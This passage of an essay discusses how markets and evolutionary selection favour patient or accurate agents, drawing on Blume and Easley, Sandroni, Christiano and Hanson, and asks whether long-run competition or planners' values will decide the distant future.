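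Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove that in complete markets, where people can bet on or insure against every possible event, only discount factors and beliefs determine who keeps a lasting share of the wealth. Attitudes to risk make no difference. Among people who are otherwise alike, the market favours those who learn by Bayes' rule and did not rule out the truth at the start. It also favours those with less to learn. If traders bet on coin tosses, for example, one who has to learn only the coin's bias does better than one who also has to learn whether each toss affects the next.

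Whether accurate traders win also depends on how they save. Blume and Easley had found that when all traders follow the same savings rule, those who maximise the expected logarithm of next period's outcome eventually hold all the wealth. If nobody does this, the winners may not be the best predictors. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, shows that when traders instead choose how much to save and have the same discount factor, the accurate ones win. In a later paper, Blume and Easley found that the conditions for survival in all this earlier work are necessary but not sufficient, so accuracy and patience don't guarantee success.

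Selecting the best individual can also discard useful information. Suppose a coin is fair, and one trader gives heads a 45% chance while another gives it 55%. Their average is right. A third, equally patient trader who believes 54% would outlast them both, and the market would then be less accurate than the first two traders' average. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* identifies this loss in the standard models and examines what happens if some traders take account of the market's consensus.

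### When nobody can take the other side of the bet

Real markets are incomplete, which can make mistakes profitable. Suppose two equally patient farmers can protect themselves against a bad harvest only by storing grain. One overestimates the risk and stores more, so he may end up richer than his better-informed neighbour. If they could trade insurance, the neighbour could sell him an overpriced policy and profit from his error. Blume and Easley found that incomplete markets don't reliably select for accurate beliefs, and that attitudes to risk can affect who survives in them.

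This matters especially for the distant future, because few people can trade with those who will live in it. Someone who foresees human extinction may prepare for it, but can't get rich by betting on it, because no one would be alive to collect.

Even complete markets select weakly for accurate beliefs about rare events. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is one in a thousand each year, and a trader thinks it is one in ten thousand. The divergence between his beliefs and the truth is only 0.0014. If his discount factor is 0.972, he will outlast an accurate trader whose discount factor is 0.970. A market could therefore leave most of the world's wealth with people who are patient enough to plan for a thousand years but badly wrong about the main danger in that period.

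### Whether the future belongs to those who value it

In 2013, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that selection for patience should make the future more altruistic than the present. Patient investors accumulate wealth, and people who care about later generations may have more children in order to influence them, or use political influence to shape institutions for the next century instead of winning today's disputes. Over a long enough time, he argued, people who care mainly about their own near future will lose influence to people who care about what the world will be like. He expected these longer-term preferences to resemble the moral views that people profess today.

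Suppose altruists start with 1% of the wealth and have a discount factor of 0.98, while everyone else has 0.97. If everyone has accurate beliefs, the altruists will hold half the wealth after about 450 years, but only if they save their money. Altruists who give it all away at once may do a great deal of good, but other savers will control the future.

Christiano also gave reasons why this hasn't already happened. Animals rarely work backwards from a distant goal. People can, but their children are imperfect copies of them and may care about different things. A foundation has a similar problem, because new staff gradually shift its values towards those of the people available to hire. He thought that selection for patience would become stronger if people could pass on their values more reliably, for example to machines.

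Critics reply that religious and political fanatics, like altruists, care about the future. Suppose a group of zealots starts with 0.1% of the wealth and has a discount factor of 0.985. The altruists' share rises to about 35% after five centuries, and they might expect it to keep rising. After a thousand years, though, they have 6% and the zealots have almost all the rest. Both groups gained wealth because they were patient, regardless of what they wanted to do with it.

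Altruists may also hesitate to act when they are unsure of the consequences. Someone with short-term aims changes an institution without worrying about its effects in two hundred years, and can still have a lasting influence on the future.

The high returns on capital that Hanson cited are evidence that selection for patience has been weak so far. If patient savers already owned most of the world's wealth, competition between them to invest it should have pushed returns down. Collins, in *Fisher on the evolution of time preference*, quotes Ronald Fisher's earlier remark that the populations of even thinly settled dominions did not seem to grow nearly as fast as money earned interest.

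Inheritance may be part of the explanation. Hanson noted on Overcoming Bias that families often become rich and then poor again within three generations, because those who learn to build wealth don't pass the habit on to their grandchildren. A small patient group with an annual discount factor of 0.98 gains about 29% per 25-year generation on everyone else, whose factor is 0.97. If more than about 23% of the group's wealth passes in each generation to heirs who spend like everyone else, the gain disappears. War, taxes and theft would also reduce the gain. High returns are therefore a reason to doubt that patient groups will take over soon, but they don't refute the theory of market selection.

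### Valuing descendants for their own sake

Hanson predicts in *On Evolved Values* that with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants. He argues that selection has already made human brains act roughly as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants, at least in the environments where they evolved. People actually have a jumble of habits and desires that happened to have this effect. An explicit goal should be more useful when environments change, because people can work out new ways to pursue it.

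He applies the prediction to both artificial and biological descendants, and to groups that reproduce as units. A powerful government would not necessarily prevent the predicted outcome. If the government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those who were good at winning its approval.

Hanson argues that spreading one habit isn't enough to win an evolutionary competition. If a person makes purple more popular but the other traits that led him to promote it become rarer, purple will eventually decline too. Similarly, an altruist who builds a useful bridge but leaves fewer descendants as a result may help civilisation now while making people like him rarer later. Hanson thinks the only way out is for a strong civilisation-wide government to stop evolution or slow it drastically, but he doesn't think this is worth the risk of stagnation and decay.

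An explicit goal helps only people who can predict what will achieve it. Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible might still make the mistake of Henrich's imagined mother and shorten the preparation of manioc. The theorems about agents suggest that reliably pursuing many long goals requires an accurate model of the world. Until people have one, those who follow inherited desires and customs may leave more descendants than those who try directly to maximise their number. Hanson himself adds that there may be several stable outcomes, and that in some of them maximising reproduction also serves other values.

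### Whether values and competition can separate

A related thesis is that expansionist values will win because civilisations that hold them will settle more of space. For example, a civilisation that worries about polluting other planets will leave some of them to less scrupulous rivals. In 1998, Hanson argued that colonists at the edge of an expanding wave would come to value whatever kept them at the edge.

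But people with very different aims have reason to expand. Carl Shulman replied in 2012 that a civilisation wanting to create many happy lives would spread almost as readily as one wanting only to spread, because it needs resources too. It could expand first and pursue its real aims later. Physics may also limit the advantage of being more eager to expand. If two civilisations travel at over 99% of the speed of light, the more eager one can be at most about 1% faster.

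If patient agents can all compete in the same way whatever their values, competition determines what everyone does for now, but not what the winners eventually do with their resources. Christiano's optimism depends on something like this, because it lets altruists match their rivals without adopting their values.

Even a civilisation that postpones most of its consumption can fall behind, though. Suppose it uses 0.1% of its resources each year for what it values, so its annual growth rate is 0.1 percentage points lower than that of a rival that reinvests everything. After a thousand years, its size relative to the rival will be about 37% of what it was at the start. After ten thousand years, it will be about 0.005%. It can avoid this by consuming nothing, but then it never gets what it wants unless the competition ends or it finds something to enjoy that uses no resources.

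Passing values on faithfully may also slow a civilisation's growth. A civilisation that insists on faithful successors has to check each one, while a less careful rival can experiment with new designs and copy itself more freely. Some countries have had great influence through colonies that later broke away. Suppose a careful group keeps all its successors faithful but grows 2% more slowly per generation than a careless group. If the careless group loses 1% of its successors to other values each generation, it will still have more faithful successors than the careful group in the long run. If it loses 3%, the careful group will have more faithful successors, but the careless group will still have more successors in total.

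Exact copying that takes few resources would make it much easier for values to become independent of competition. Machines might make such copying possible, as Finnveden and colleagues argue, and it would help if the machines could inspect one another's designs. But even if copying is exact, a complicated machine may not keep its goals after it redesigns itself. The historical evidence is mixed. Authoritarian governments try hardest to control what people believe, yet the most powerful societies today are not the ones that have gone furthest in controlling belief. The long-lived constitutions and religions that Assadi cites are evidence on the other side.

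### Who would be in control

If competition does eventually leave the future to planners, they would have foresight and perhaps control. But selection would have favoured them partly because of their goals, so it is unclear how much of that control would be theirs rather than selection's.

The two views differ on what would happen if someone changed what the leading planners want. If Hanson is right, planners who stop valuing descendants will lose ground to planners who value them. The same goal will win from many starting points and recover after a disturbance, so selection will control which goal wins, without any foresight, and the planners will control only how to pursue it. If Christiano is right, selection will put patient people in charge without determining what they do. Planners with new goals will do just as well provided they remain patient, and the distant future will follow the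 new goals.

The planners might also end the competition. Selection would still have a lasting influence through the goals it had given them, but would no longer correct departures from those goals. The planners could then decide to have fewer descendants.
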